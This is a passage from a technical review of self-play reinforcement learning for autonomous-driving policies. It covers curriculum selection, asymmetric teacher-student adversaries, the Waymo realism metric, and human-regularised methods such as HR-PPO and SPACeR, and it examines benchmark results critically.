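Some programmed cars use the IDM formula in a default, assertive or cautious mode and may switch modes during an episode. Others plan ahead like PDM-Closed, comparing several possible paths and choosing the best. The scenes also contain construction zones, crashed and parked vehicles, jaywalkers, and pedestrians who use crosswalks. The mixture changes between episodes. Cars driven by the learning policy also vary in their rewards and handling. The simulator hides the goal from 30% of them, so they must drive sensibly without knowing their destination.

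The resulting policy scored 94.19 on Val14, slightly above GIGAFLOW's 93.8. It was somewhat better at avoiding at-fault collisions (99.0 against 98.4) but made slightly less progress. On interPlan's 80 scenes, it scored 70.87, compared with 42.10 for the simple-reward policy from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*.

Rule-based planners usually have to give up some performance on either Val14 or interPlan to do better on the other. Wu and colleagues cite a planner that scores 92.28 on Val14 and 42.00 on interPlan when it compares 15 paths at each step. When it compares 60, its interPlan score rises to 63.66 and its Val14 score drops to 91.60. The TerraZero policy used the same network weights for both benchmarks.

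However, much of the traffic in these tests is familiar to the policy. The vehicles on Val14 use the IDM formula, as do some of the cars in training. InterPlan tests driving around construction sites, accidents and jaywalkers, all of which TerraZero adds to its training scenes. Wu and colleagues attribute the high interPlan score to this similarity. The result shows that the mixture prepares a policy for the hazards included in training, but not how the policy would cope with drivers whose behavior nobody programmed.

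The policy faced unfamiliar behaviour in a separate test, where all other road users replayed their recorded movements. Wu and colleagues trained five versions on maps from different places and scored each one by the worst of four safety measures. The average scores ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740 out of 1, and no version did consistently better on maps like those it had trained on. Scores varied much more by test city, averaging 0.54 in Las Vegas and over 0.8 in the other nuPlan cities. So the training carried over well to new streets, but there are no comparable scores for a policy trained without the programmed road users.

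Wu and colleagues also did not run the policy on BehaviorBench. Testing it there with the SMART cars and the cautious self-play cars would be especially useful, since neither type appears in TerraZero's training. Comparing two policies on that test that differ only in whether they trained with programmed drivers would show how much mixing those drivers into training contributes.

### Choosing harder scenes

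A training system can spend more time on the scenes its policy handles poorly instead of adding new kinds of drivers. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz et al., 2026) applies this idea to self-play in GPUDrive. The system scores each recorded scene by how useful it is to practise and selects high-scoring scenes more often. It also returns to scenes it has not used for a while, because their scores may be out of date.

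They compare seven ways of scoring a scene. One uses the share p of drivers that reach their goals:

usefulness = p · (1 − p)

This score is 0.25 when half the drivers succeed, 0.09 when 90% succeed and about 0.01 when 99% succeed. A scene where every driver fails also scores zero, since the policy is unlikely to learn much from it yet. Another method compares the best return a driver has earned in the scene with the return the critic now predicts.

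With 1,000 training scenes, the best methods reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenes about a billion transitions earlier than uniform sampling, which saved 77% of the training time. With 80,000 scenes, the p · (1 − p) method needed 72% fewer transitions. At that scale, simply favouring scenes with many vehicles worked equally well.

Self-play makes this selection harder because a scene's difficulty changes as its drivers learn. Koprulu and colleagues observed that when an update helps some cars, their new paths create conflicts for others. Crowded scenes therefore stay useful for longer, and old scores quickly become unreliable.

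This method saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't introduce any unfamiliar drivers. Every controlled car in these tests runs the same policy, and a car can count as successful even if it collides on its way to the goal. *CounterPlay* tests a version of this curriculum with unfamiliar drivers, after using it to train its original policy for another billion transitions. The mean score on the interactive scenes was 58.8, compared with 58.7 for ordinary self-play. The added training was short, and the policy had already trained extensively. Even so, selecting hard scenes apparently doesn't help much when the policy keeps responding to them in the same way.

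### Adversaries that have to show a solution

None of these methods rewards a car for causing a crash. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024) at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto argue that this limits ordinary self-play, because drivers with a common objective learn to cooperate and their traffic becomes uneventful. They therefore train two policies with different aims, a teacher and a student. The teacher tries to create situations in which the student crashes, but it must also show that the crash was avoidable.

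The simulator runs each situation twice from the same starting positions. In one run, the teacher controls some of the cars and tries to make the student's cars crash. In the other, the teacher controls every car and tries to get them all through safely. Leaving aside a term for realism, its reward is:

teacher's reward = student's collisions − collisions when the teacher drives every car

If a truck blocks every lane too suddenly for anyone to stop, the student and the teacher both crash, and the teacher's reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If a car cuts in and the teacher brakes in time but the student doesn't, the teacher's reward is 1. The reward therefore favours situations just beyond the student's current ability, which addresses the problem of overly strong adversaries that teach a policy only to stand still.

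The teacher could still exploit the setup by driving more gently when it controls all the cars. To prevent this, the simulator can record the attacking cars' actions in one run and replay them exactly in the other. Both policies also lose reward for departing from recorded human driving, which makes the teacher less likely to produce absurd attacks.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if neither policy can improve, the student fails in a solvable and sufficiently realistic situation only when every way to solve it is much less realistic than the failure. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any policy and that training reaches an exact equilibrium, so it describes an ideal case rather than the trained driver. In their experiments, the method reduced collisions in ordinary and rare situations. They also used the resulting traffic to train a separate driving system, which reached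 more goals and crashed less than systems trained with conventional adversaries or on real data alone.

*CounterPlay* similarly requires someone to demonstrate a solution before the policy learns from a failure. But it relies on failures that occur in ordinary self-play, while the teacher in Zhang and colleagues' method searches for them. The teacher could therefore find weaknesses that *CounterPlay* misses because a selfish driver has no reason to exploit them.

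*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* takes the more direct approach of training the traffic to lower the tested driver's whole return. It reports better performance in a range of rare dangers for reinforcement-learning policies and other planners. But it depends on detailed simulators that limit how much training is practical, whereas self-play in fast, simple simulators can reach 100 billion transitions in less than a day.

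It is unclear whether self-play or adversarial training produces the more robust driver. No large-scale study appears to have compared them using the same simulator, the same amount of training experience and the same unfamiliar traffic for testing.

There also appears to be no published test of a large-scale self-play driving policy against an opponent trained specifically to defeat it. None of BehaviorBench's eight kinds of traffic is designed to find the tested policy's weaknesses. The cautious cars happened to cause problems for the simple-reward policy, and an opponent that learned from each encounter could presumably cause more. In two-player Diplomacy, an opponent trained to defeat a very strong self-play agent usually beat it.

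Researchers could run a similar test for driving by freezing the finished policy and training another driver to cause collisions with it. They would need to count only collisions that a competent driver could have avoided, since being hit by a car that rams everyone is not evidence of a flaw in the policy. They could do this with Zhang and colleagues' rule, under which the teacher gains nothing from a crash unless it can drive the same scene safely itself.

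## Measuring human-likeness and training for it

On a real road, most of the drivers a policy meets would be people, not copies of itself or opponents trained to defeat it. A policy can fit in with people by resembling them, for instance by driving at similar speeds and leaving similar gaps. It can also fit in by coordinating with them, which means settling who goes first without a crash or a standoff. Resemblance is much easier to measure because it requires only recordings of human driving.

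### Resembling people and coordinating with them

People could easily share the road with a car that drives 20% slower than everyone else but always gives way where they expect it to, even though it doesn't resemble a human driver. Another car might have ordinary speeds and following distances but pull out of side streets when it should wait.

Cornelisse and colleagues found a case of resemblance to human driving without coordination when they compared their self-play policies with the imitation network SMART. The realism score in the table is Waymo's measure of this resemblance.

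| Policy | Realism score | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.755 | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Regularised self-play | 0.725 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Pure self-play | 0.680 | 1.0% | 2.1% |

SMART drove most like people, but its copies collided with each other about 30 times as often as copies of the regularised policy did. Drivers trained by pure self-play coordinated fairly well with each other but drove least like people.

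### How the Waymo score works

The realism score comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a competition for traffic simulators. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) define realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. They argue that a low collision rate does not prove realism, since traffic that never moves can have a rate near zero.

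The difficulty is that each scene has only one recorded future. A driver who turned left might just as well have gone straight. WOSAC therefore measures how probable the recorded future is according to the simulator, in five steps:

1. The simulator receives the map and one second of recorded movement, and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds.
2. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, the values from all 32 versions and all 80 time steps go into one histogram.
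3. Each of the 80 recorded values then gets a probability, which is the share of simulated values in the same histogram bin.
4. These probabilities are combined into a likelihood for that feature.
5. The score averages the likelihoods over road users and takes a weighted mean over features.

The formula for the fourth step, which *SceneDiffuser* (2024) sets out in terms of negative log-likelihoods, amounts to a geometric mean:

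likelihood = exp( average over time of log p(recorded value) )

Suppose a recorded car spends 60 of its 80 steps at 8–10 m/s and the other 20 at 10–12 m/s. If 40% of the simulated speeds fall in the first bin and 10% in the second, the likelihood is exp(0.75 · ln 0.4 + 0.25 · ln 0.1), or about 0.28. If the simulated car usually drives faster, so that only 5% of its speeds fall in the first bin and still 10% in the second, the likelihood drops to about 0.06.

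Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists the features in three groups:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, and the angular versions of both.
- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision.
- **Map:** leaving the road, distance to the road edge and, since 2025, running red lights.

Wang and colleagues note that these groups largely overlap with what nuPlan scores. Cornelisse reports in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and leaving the road each account for 25% of the weight, while the four motion features together account for 20%.

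Even exact copies of the recording score below 1. If a car spends half its time in one speed bin and half in another, 32 exact copies of its drive give each recorded speed a probability of 0.5. On scenes without labelling errors, Cornelisse got 0.82 for exact copies and 0.454 for random driving, so a score is hard to interpret without such reference points.

### What the score misses

Each histogram pools all the time steps, so it doesn't record the order of events. Suppose a person waited four seconds at the one-lane gap and then drove at 8 m/s for four seconds. A simulated car that drove first and then stopped would have the same speed histogram, and therefore the same speed likelihood, even though it took the other driver's turn. The score can therefore miss mistakes in who goes first, the kind that matters most for coordination.

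Collisions count at most once per simulated version. Cornelisse tested this by adding artificial collisions to copies of recorded drives. One collision in each of the 32 versions cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but a collision at every time step of a single version barely changed it.

Errors in the recordings also distort the score. In 5,000 Waymo scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Nearly all of these collisions must be labelling errors, since the recordings show ordinary driving. A simulator scores higher if it reproduces these errors. Cornelisse constructed a policy that repeats every human path exactly but never registers a collision or a departure from the road. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

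### GIGAFLOW's 0.62

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested GIGAFLOW on WOSAC without training it on Waymo's scenes. WOSAC doesn't provide the road users' destinations, so the researchers sampled possible ones from the map and favoured those the critic scored highly. The policy controlled only the vehicles and bicycles.

GIGAFLOW scored 0.619, ahead of five entries trained on human driving and behind five others. The table compares some components of its score with those for recorded drivers, stationary traffic, and InteractionFormer, the best imitation model in the comparison. All scores use the 2023 version of the metric.

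| Component | Recorded drivers | InteractionFormer | GIGAFLOW | Stationary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.561 | 0.429 | 0.261 | 0.041 |
| Acceleration | 0.330 | 0.239 | 0.253 | 0.061 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.485 | 0.378 | 0.316 | 0.055 |
| Collisions | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Leaving the road | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.858 |
| Overall | 0.722 | 0.659 | 0.619 | 0.501 |

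GIGAFLOW's overall score of 0.62 is just over halfway between the 0.50 of cars that never move and the 0.72 of recorded drivers. Its collision score is almost exactly the same as that of the stationary cars, so that component is no evidence of human-like driving.

GIGAFLOW's clearest weakness is speed. All ten imitation models scored higher than it on speed, between 0.331 and 0.475, although only one scored higher on acceleration. Its cars apparently speed up and slow down plausibly but travel at the wrong speeds.

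Part of the score also doesn't depend on driving decisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues raised the score by two points by adding small random shifts to every simulated position to imitate sensor noise.

The results on Waymax were similar. GIGAFLOW's average displacement error was 5.87 m, compared with 2.26 m for the behaviour-cloning policy. Driving the human's exact route faster than the human did would produce such an error, and GIGAFLOW did travel farther than the humans, with route progress of 146% on average and 107% in total.

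Cornelisse and colleagues found that their pure self-play policy was off by 13.33 m along the direction of travel but only 2.39 m sideways. It also finished its trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the regularised policy. Discounting, which favours arriving sooner, explains much of this speed. GIGAFLOW's policy has the same incentive, and its reward has no term for speed limits.

A basic self-play policy in PufferDrive also has this weakness. It scores 0.323 for motion on PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, a version of the test that gives each driver its destination. That score is closer to random driving (0.238) than to recorded drivers (0.574).

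### What replayed traffic cannot show

Log replay, in which the other vehicles follow recorded human trajectories, is the usual test of how well a policy coordinates with people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky reason that if a policy collides more often with replayed humans than with copies of itself, it has probably failed to anticipate what people do.

Because replayed cars don't react, the test can count collisions that a real driver would have prevented. It can also be too lenient, since in a run without a collision, a real driver might have braked hard, swerved into another lane or closed the gap before the car got there. Replay also can't show whether people understand what the car is about to do, which affects who goes first at a junction and matters even if nobody crashes.

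Cornelisse and Vinitsky say that only real driving can establish whether a policy is compatible with people. They could not test with live drivers, and suggest cross-play or people driving in virtual reality as better substitutes than replay alone. Two years later, Cornelisse and colleagues still used only replays and IDM cars in place of people, and list the move to real roads as an open question.

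No published study appears to have put a large-scale self-play driving policy among live human drivers and measured how well it coordinated with them. Xiaomi's road video does not measure this. Such a study could be small, since the Hanabi test needed only 20 people.

### Pulling self-play toward human driving

Regularised self-play is meant to produce policies that drive like people and coordinate with them. Researchers first train a network to imitate recorded human driving, usually by behaviour cloning. They then freeze this network, called the anchor, and train a new policy by self-play with a penalty for departing from it.

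The penalty applies in every situation the policy reaches during self-play, including those absent from the recordings. It therefore guides the policy at every step, but the guidance may be poor in situations unlike those the anchor learned from.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL(p‖q) = sum over actions of p(action) · ln( p(action) / q(action) )

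It is zero when the two are identical, and its unit is the nat. It also depends on which set comes first. Suppose that in some situation the anchor brakes with probability 0.7 and goes with probability 0.3, while the policy brakes with probability 0.1 and goes with probability 0.9. Then:

KL(anchor‖policy) = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.9) = 1.03 nats

KL(policy‖anchor) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.3) = 0.79 nats

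With the anchor first, the penalty is largest when the policy rarely or never does something people often do. If people pass a parked van on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a policy that goes left 99% of the time incurs a penalty of 1.61 nats. The penalty is only 0.64 nats with the policy first, because people often pass on the left.

The numbers swap when the policy often does something people rarely do. If people stay in their lane 99% of the time and the policy swerves half the time, the penalty is 0.64 nats with the anchor first and 1.61 with the policy first.

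Cornelisse and Vinitsky put the anchor first, as do Cornelisse and colleagues, while the later method SPACeR puts the policy first. SPACeR's order appears better at preventing strange manoeuvres, and the other order appears to keep more of the variety in human driving. There is little evidence on which works better on the road.

A small penalty can have a large effect when the reward doesn't favour one convention over another. At the one-lane gap, "right goes" and "left goes" both earn 0.5 on average. Suppose people follow "right goes" 90% of the time. With the policy as the first argument, the KL divergence is 0.11 nats for a policy that always follows their rule and 2.30 for one that always does the opposite. Even at a penalty weight of 0.06, the human rule scores 0.13 higher.

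However, the penalty has to apply from early in training. Once all drivers have settled on "left goes", a single car on the right that switches to the human rule crashes and gets −10, which far outweighs the 0.13 it saves.

The method comes from research on the game Diplomacy, where pulling self-play toward human play helped agents cooperate with people. Driving is harder in that a reward for reaching a destination leaves out most of what people consider good driving, whereas a game's rules define success exactly. Cornelisse and Vinitsky rely on the pull toward human driving to supply the rest, and say it is unclear whether a KL penalty can do that.

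### HR-PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky called their 2024 method Human-Regularized PPO, or HR-PPO. It minimises

(1 − λ) · (PPO loss) + λ · KL(anchor‖policy)

where the PPO loss is, in essence, the negative of the quantity that PPO maximises. They tried nine values of λ between 0.001 and 0.2 and chose 0.06. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and cars that crashed or left the road disappeared from the scene.

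The experiments used Nocturne, a much slower simulator than GPUDrive, because GPUDrive was not yet available. Training on just 200 Waymo scenes took about five days on one graphics processor and covered 140 million steps. The anchor learned from the same scenes, about 30 minutes of driving, using only the path of Waymo's own car because the recordings of other vehicles are noisier.

The anchor predicted 97–99% of the recorded actions correctly, but when it drove all the cars, they reached only about half their goals. The table gives results for 10,000 scenes not used in training.

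| Policy | Goals reached among copies | Collisions among copies | Goals reached among replays | Collisions among replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Pure self-play | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| HR-PPO | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |
| HR-PPO, one learner among replays | 76.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% | 11.4% |

Regularisation nearly halved the policy's collisions when it drove among replayed recordings of human drivers, and slightly increased the share of goals it reached. The abstract reports better results, with 93% of goals reached and 3% of cars colliding, but these come from the 200 training scenes, with copies of the policy controlling every car.

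The lower collision rate among copies is less certain. In a smaller experiment with ten random seeds and 50 scenes, HR-PPO's drivers collided with each other more often than pure self-play drivers (5.0% compared with 3.3%). HR-PPO's main benefit is therefore in handling human paths.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky also report that self-play worked better than training one car directly among the replays. Cars trained in self-play reached their goals more often, but the single learner had fewer collisions with replayed humans. The single learner also generated less experience per scene.

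HR-PPO's advantage over pure self-play was largest where vehicles' paths crossed. In the training scenes, agents trained by pure self-play collided with replayed humans in 40–65% of cases when their path crossed at least one other. In the same situations, the collision rate for HR-PPO agents was 5 to 8 percentage points higher with replayed humans than with copies of themselves. The overall averages understate HR-PPO's advantage because 73% of the recorded vehicles never crossed another's path.

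After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that HR-PPO's drivers kept more distance and that their style matched the recordings better, which made it easier to anticipate the other cars. Speed measurements support the conclusion about style. When the policy drove every car in the training scenes, its average speed error relative to the humans was 1.82 m/s, compared with 5.07 m/s without regularisation.

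The policy also avoided many of its anchor's mistakes. Converting the recordings into simulator actions introduces errors. Randomly chosen cars replaying those actions left the road in 12.2% of tests, compared with 3.5% for HR-PPO's drivers in the training scenes. However, the off-road rate rose with the strength of the penalty, so some of the anchor's errors carried over.

### SPACeR

A better model of human driving might make a better anchor. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, tested this idea with a version of SMART given extra training, called CAT-K, to stay close to human paths when it is doing the driving. SMART works somewhat like a language model. It divides movement into 200 short motions, called tokens, and predicts each road user's next token from the scene so far.

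This reference model has 3.2 million parameters and was trained on about 500,000 scenes. The self-play policy has about 65,000 parameters, no memory, and a view limited to 50 metres. Both choose from the same 200 tokens, so the training system can compare their probabilities directly. The reference model never has to generate traffic, so each batch of experience needs only one pass through it.

SPACeR uses the reference model in two ways. It adds a term to the reward, and it subtracts a KL penalty from the quantity that PPO maximises:

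reward = task reward + α · ln(reference probability of the chosen action)

objective = PPO objective − β · KL(policy‖reference)

The extra reward favours always choosing the most common action. If the reference model brakes with probability 0.7 and goes with probability 0.3, the extra reward is −0.36 for braking and −1.20 for going. A driver that always brakes averages −0.36, while one that copies the human mix averages −0.61. The KL penalty instead favours copying the human mix, because only then is it zero.

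The experiments support this. Adding only the extra reward to the basic task reward changed the realism score from 0.70 to 0.69, whereas adding only the KL penalty raised it to 0.73. With the penalty in place, Chang and colleagues could drop the reward for reaching a goal, evidently because the reference model was enough to keep the cars moving. The score then reached 0.74.

The table gives the main results for vehicles. Minimum displacement error is the average distance from the human path in the closest of the 32 simulated versions.

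| Method | Realism score | Motion features | Minimum displacement error | Scenes simulated per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.7 m | 212 |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 0.341 | 12.3 m | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.1 m | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.8 m | 22.5 |
| SMART with CAT-K training | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.5 m | 22.5 |

SPACeR's overall score lies between those of the two imitation models. Both imitation models follow human movements more closely, but SPACeR runs almost ten times as fast, and its simulated drivers collide and leave the road less often. Chang and colleagues obtained similar gains for pedestrians and cyclists, scoring 0.729 versus 0.648 for pure self-play.

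The reference model's size does not explain SPACeR's lead over HR-PPO. SPACeR reached 0.732 even with a reference model of 0.3 million parameters, which itself scored 0.636. The strength of the penalty may matter more. Chang and colleagues set the penalty weight to 0.01 in their version of HR-PPO because larger values made training unstable, but they could raise it to 1.0 in SPACeR. SPACeR's reference model also receives the whole scene as input, while HR-PPO's anchor has the same limited view as the policy.

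Most of this evidence measures how closely simulated drivers resemble human ones. Chang and colleagues also tested SPACeR's drivers as traffic by scoring 38 other planners in three settings: among replayed cars, cars driven by the CAT-K model, and SPACeR's cars. The scores among SPACeR's cars correlated less with the replay scores than the CAT-K scores did, which they interpret as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more realistically. Replay is an unrealistic test, but a low correlation with it is weak support for that interpretation, since traffic that reacted unrealistically could also produce one.

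In the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists also followed their recorded paths during training. Cornelisse and colleagues object that because the policy practised around real human movements, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reference model.

SPACeR takes little compute to run but much more to train. Training for one billion steps takes 24 to 48 hours on one graphics processor, and the memory that the reference model needs roughly halves the training speed. The reference model must itself be trained beforehand, on 16 processors. Chang and colleagues varied that model's size and its number of tokens, but not the amount of human driving it learned from.

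## How much human driving data is needed

The HR-PPO and SPACeR experiments did not establish how much human driving data an anchor needs. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues measured this by training the same kind of self-play policy with each of four anchors, fitted to 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving.

### Four anchors and a simple reward

As with HR-PPO, the anchors learned only from the path of Waymo's own car, driven by an expert. Their training sets correspond to 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 scenes of nine seconds each, or about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving.

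An anchor has to predict actions, but the recordings contain positions, so the researchers calculated which action would take the car from each recorded position to the next. An action in this simulator combines a small move forward, a small move sideways and a change of heading, each from a fixed list of values, so they rounded each calculated action to the nearest values on the lists. They then trained the anchor to assign high probability to the rounded actions.

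The researchers froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch for 20 billion transitions, or about 63 years of driving. The policy controlled every road user. Its only rewards were +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.075. Training took about 15 hours on one consumer GPU. For comparison, the researchers trained a pure self-play policy with the same settings but no KL penalty, and the imitation model SMART on the same four sets of scenes. They also tested a released version of SMART trained on the whole dataset.

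The table shows the results in 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed traffic.

| Human driving | SMART, at-fault collisions | Self-play, at-fault collisions | Self-play, all collisions | Self-play, off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
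| 52 days (whole dataset) | 1.6% | – | – | – |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut the at-fault collision rate to a third of the rate with self-play alone. This was less than half the rate of SMART trained on all the data. With more than thirty minutes of data, the at-fault rate changed by no more than its margin of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, but total collisions kept falling.

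Cornelisse and colleagues considered whether Waymo's recordings are so alike that any method could learn from a few of them. SMART's 12.5% with the same 30 minutes is evidence against this. However, SMART's small-data versions had about 3 million parameters and used standard settings, so an imitation model tuned for 200 scenes could probably do better.

### More cars off the road

The anchor also made some results worse. Off-road events rose from 0.6% to 1.4% with 30 minutes of data. With only 10 minutes, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, even though at-fault collisions fell.

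These drawbacks almost cancel the benefit in the paper's combined score, the share of trips that reach the goal without a collision or an off-road event. Pure self-play completed 96.7% of trips this way, compared with 94.1% for the 10-minute anchor, 96.8% for 30 minutes and 97.6% for 30 hours. A small amount of human data therefore changed the types of failure more than the overall failure rate.

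Some of the extra off-road events may not be driving errors. When the researchers replayed the human drives exactly, the simulator still recorded an off-road event in 0.8% of tests. The rate was 1.2% after they rounded the actions to the listed values. A policy that drives where people drive will encounter the same map errors, while one trained by pure self-play can learn to stay clear of the mapped edge.

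### How hard the cars hit

Cornelisse and colleagues also estimated how severe the at-fault collisions were, using the change in the tested car's velocity at impact:

change in velocity = (other vehicle's mass ÷ combined mass) × 1.1 × closing speed

When one car hits another of equal mass at a closing speed of 10 m/s, its velocity changes by 5.5 m/s, or about 12 mph. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change exceeds 15 mph (6.7 m/s), which happened in 23.3% of collisions under pure self-play and 2.0% under the regularised policy. The largest change was 14.8 m/s under pure self-play and 7.4 m/s under the regularised policy. The two policies differed much less in the share of collisions above 5 mph, at 62% and 57% respectively.

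These percentages come from few crashes. The paper lists 213 at-fault collisions for pure self-play and 62 for the regularised policy, but no whole number of crashes out of 62 gives the published 2.0%. All the published percentages for the regularised policy fit a total of 51, with one crash above 15 mph. The percentages for pure self-play fit 20 severe crashes out of 86 or 40 out of 172. Severe crashes were clearly rarer with the regularised policy, but one crash is too few to estimate how much rarer.

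The measure also covers only the people inside the tested car. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the car's velocity changes by about 0.5 m/s, so the crash would count among the mildest even though it could kill the pedestrian.

### Pace and realism

With the anchor, trips averaged 64 steps instead of 38. The error along the direction of travel more than halved, to 5.6 metres, and the sideways error nearly halved, to 1.3 metres. In the researchers' videos, the regularised policy kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions.

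The training settings caused part of the hurry that the anchor corrected. The discount factor was 0.99 for each tenth of a second, so every second of delay reduced the goal reward by almost 10%. In GIGAFLOW, a second of delay reduces it by about 0.3%. Arriving after 64 steps instead of 38 lowers the discounted reward from 0.68 to 0.53, a large penalty for driving more calmly. A milder discount might have slowed the pure self-play cars without any human data, but the study did not test this.

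Thirty minutes of human driving data raised Waymo's realism score from 0.680 to 0.725. More data did not raise it further, and the researchers suspect that the anchor's quality limits the score. Chang and colleagues used a much larger anchor in SPACeR and improved on their own pure self-play baseline by 0.031, less than the 0.045 gain from thirty minutes of data. The two projects used different training setups, so this comparison doesn't show which anchor is better, but it gives little reason to expect that a larger dataset alone would make the cars much more human-like.

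### The 200 hardest scenes

Self-play's advantage over imitation almost disappears in the study's 200 difficult scenes, where cars interact most. Each self-play policy trained on 50,000 scenes.

| Policy | At-fault collisions among replays | All collisions among replays | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | 4.9% | 8.7% | 90.8% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of data | 2.6% | 6.0% | 93.1% |
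| Self-play with 30 hours of data | 2.1% | 4.2% | 94.9% |
| SMART, whole dataset | 2.7% | 5.4% | 43.3% |

The paper's discussion states that regularised self-play keeps the same lead over SMART here. The reported at-fault collision rates contradict this, since 2.6% and 2.7% are practically equal. SMART completed far fewer trips, but this is partly due to the test's design, because the self-play policy is given its destination while SMART only predicts plausible movements.

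Thirty hours of data may be worthwhile in these scenes, since total collisions fell from 6.0% to 4.2%. The at-fault rate is less consistent. Among policies trained on 10,000 scenes, it rose from 2.4% with 30 minutes of data to 3.5% with 30 hours.

Some of the remaining collisions are almost unavoidable because a replayed car cuts abruptly into the tested car's lane. Cornelisse and colleagues still regard close coordination as a weakness of their method. They suggest letting the anchor drive some of the other cars during self-play, or adding a final stage of training on difficult human recordings, in which the other cars do not respond to the policy.

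### How a weak anchor improves a strong policy

The 30-minute anchor drives poorly on its own. It completed only 37% of trips safely among replayed cars, while the policy it guided completed 97%. It is better at predicting human actions. In unseen recordings, it picked the exact human action 36% of the time and came within five values on the list 87% of the time. When it drives, its errors lead it into situations unlike those in its training data, a problem called covariate shift. In self-play, the policy drives, and the anchor only provides probabilities for the situation the policy has reached.

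The policy can also overrule those probabilities. Take a single decision, and suppose the policy maximises its expected return minus the penalty. The best probabilities are then:

probability of an action = 0.075 × (anchor's probability) ÷ (c − expected return of the action)

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the anchor pulls out of a side street 30% of the time and waits 70% of the time. If both actions have the same expected return, the best policy copies that mix. If pulling out lowers the expected return by 0.05, the best policy pulls out about 20% of the time. If it lowers the return by 1, as a guaranteed crash might, the figure drops to 2%.

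The anchor therefore influences the policy most where different actions earn nearly the same reward, as two workable conventions often do. Where the anchor is badly wrong, the reward mostly determines what the policy does. But the policy still gives a bad action some probability whenever the anchor does, which may be another reason for the extra off-road events.

Choosing among conventions also takes much less information than learning to drive. Lerer and Peysakhovich make this argument for a simplified game in which two players take turns switching to their best response. The convention they reach depends on their starting policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that editing those policies to match a few observed actions never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the observed convention, and that the right observation enlarges it. The proof assumes that play always settles and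 that moving one player closer to a convention also moves the other player's best response closer to it. Keeping to one side of the road roughly fits these assumptions.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's analysis also shows that letting the observations influence training permanently can make otherwise unstable outcomes stable. In a game where five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who made the same choice, normally only all-A and all-B are stable. If a rule forces one player always to choose A, then four Bs and one A is stable too. To avoid such side effects, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest fading out the influence of the observations during training, although a constant weight caused no visible problems in their own experiments. Cornelisse and colleagues kept the weight constant.

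Cornelisse and colleagues don't know how much depends on an anchor's driving skill or on how evenly it spreads its probabilities. Comparing the four anchors doesn't show which properties matter, because more data changed their accuracy and their driving together. The researchers also can't say exactly how reinforcement learning corrects an anchor's mistakes, or predict how much human data, or what kind, another task would need.

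### What "2,500 times less data" counts

The paper's headline claim is that its method needs 2,500 times less human driving data than comparable imitation learning. This ratio counts only the time Waymo's own car spends in the scenes. The full dataset has 500,000 nine-second scenes, or 75,000 minutes, and the anchor used 30 minutes. Other ways of counting give very different ratios.

| What one counts | SMART, whole dataset | Self-play with 30 minutes of data | Ratio |
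|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time of Waymo's own car | 75,000 minutes | 30 minutes | 2,500 |
| Human transitions, with about five road users per scene for SMART | 225 million | 18,000 | 12,500 |
| Recorded scenes used for any purpose | 500,000 | Up to 50,000 | 10 or more |

The second row favours the method even more, because the released SMART model learned from every road user in a scene. The third row includes the scenes that supplied maps, starting positions and goals for self-play. With only ten such scenes, the policy caused collisions in 14% of tests despite its 30-minute anchor.

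The method's history supports the same conclusion. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also used 30 minutes of human driving as the anchor for HR-PPO, which collided with replayed humans far more often. The two tests differ in simulator and in which cars the policy controlled, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the amount of human driving stayed the same, while self-play grew from 200 scenes to as many as 50,000 and used over 140 times as much experience.

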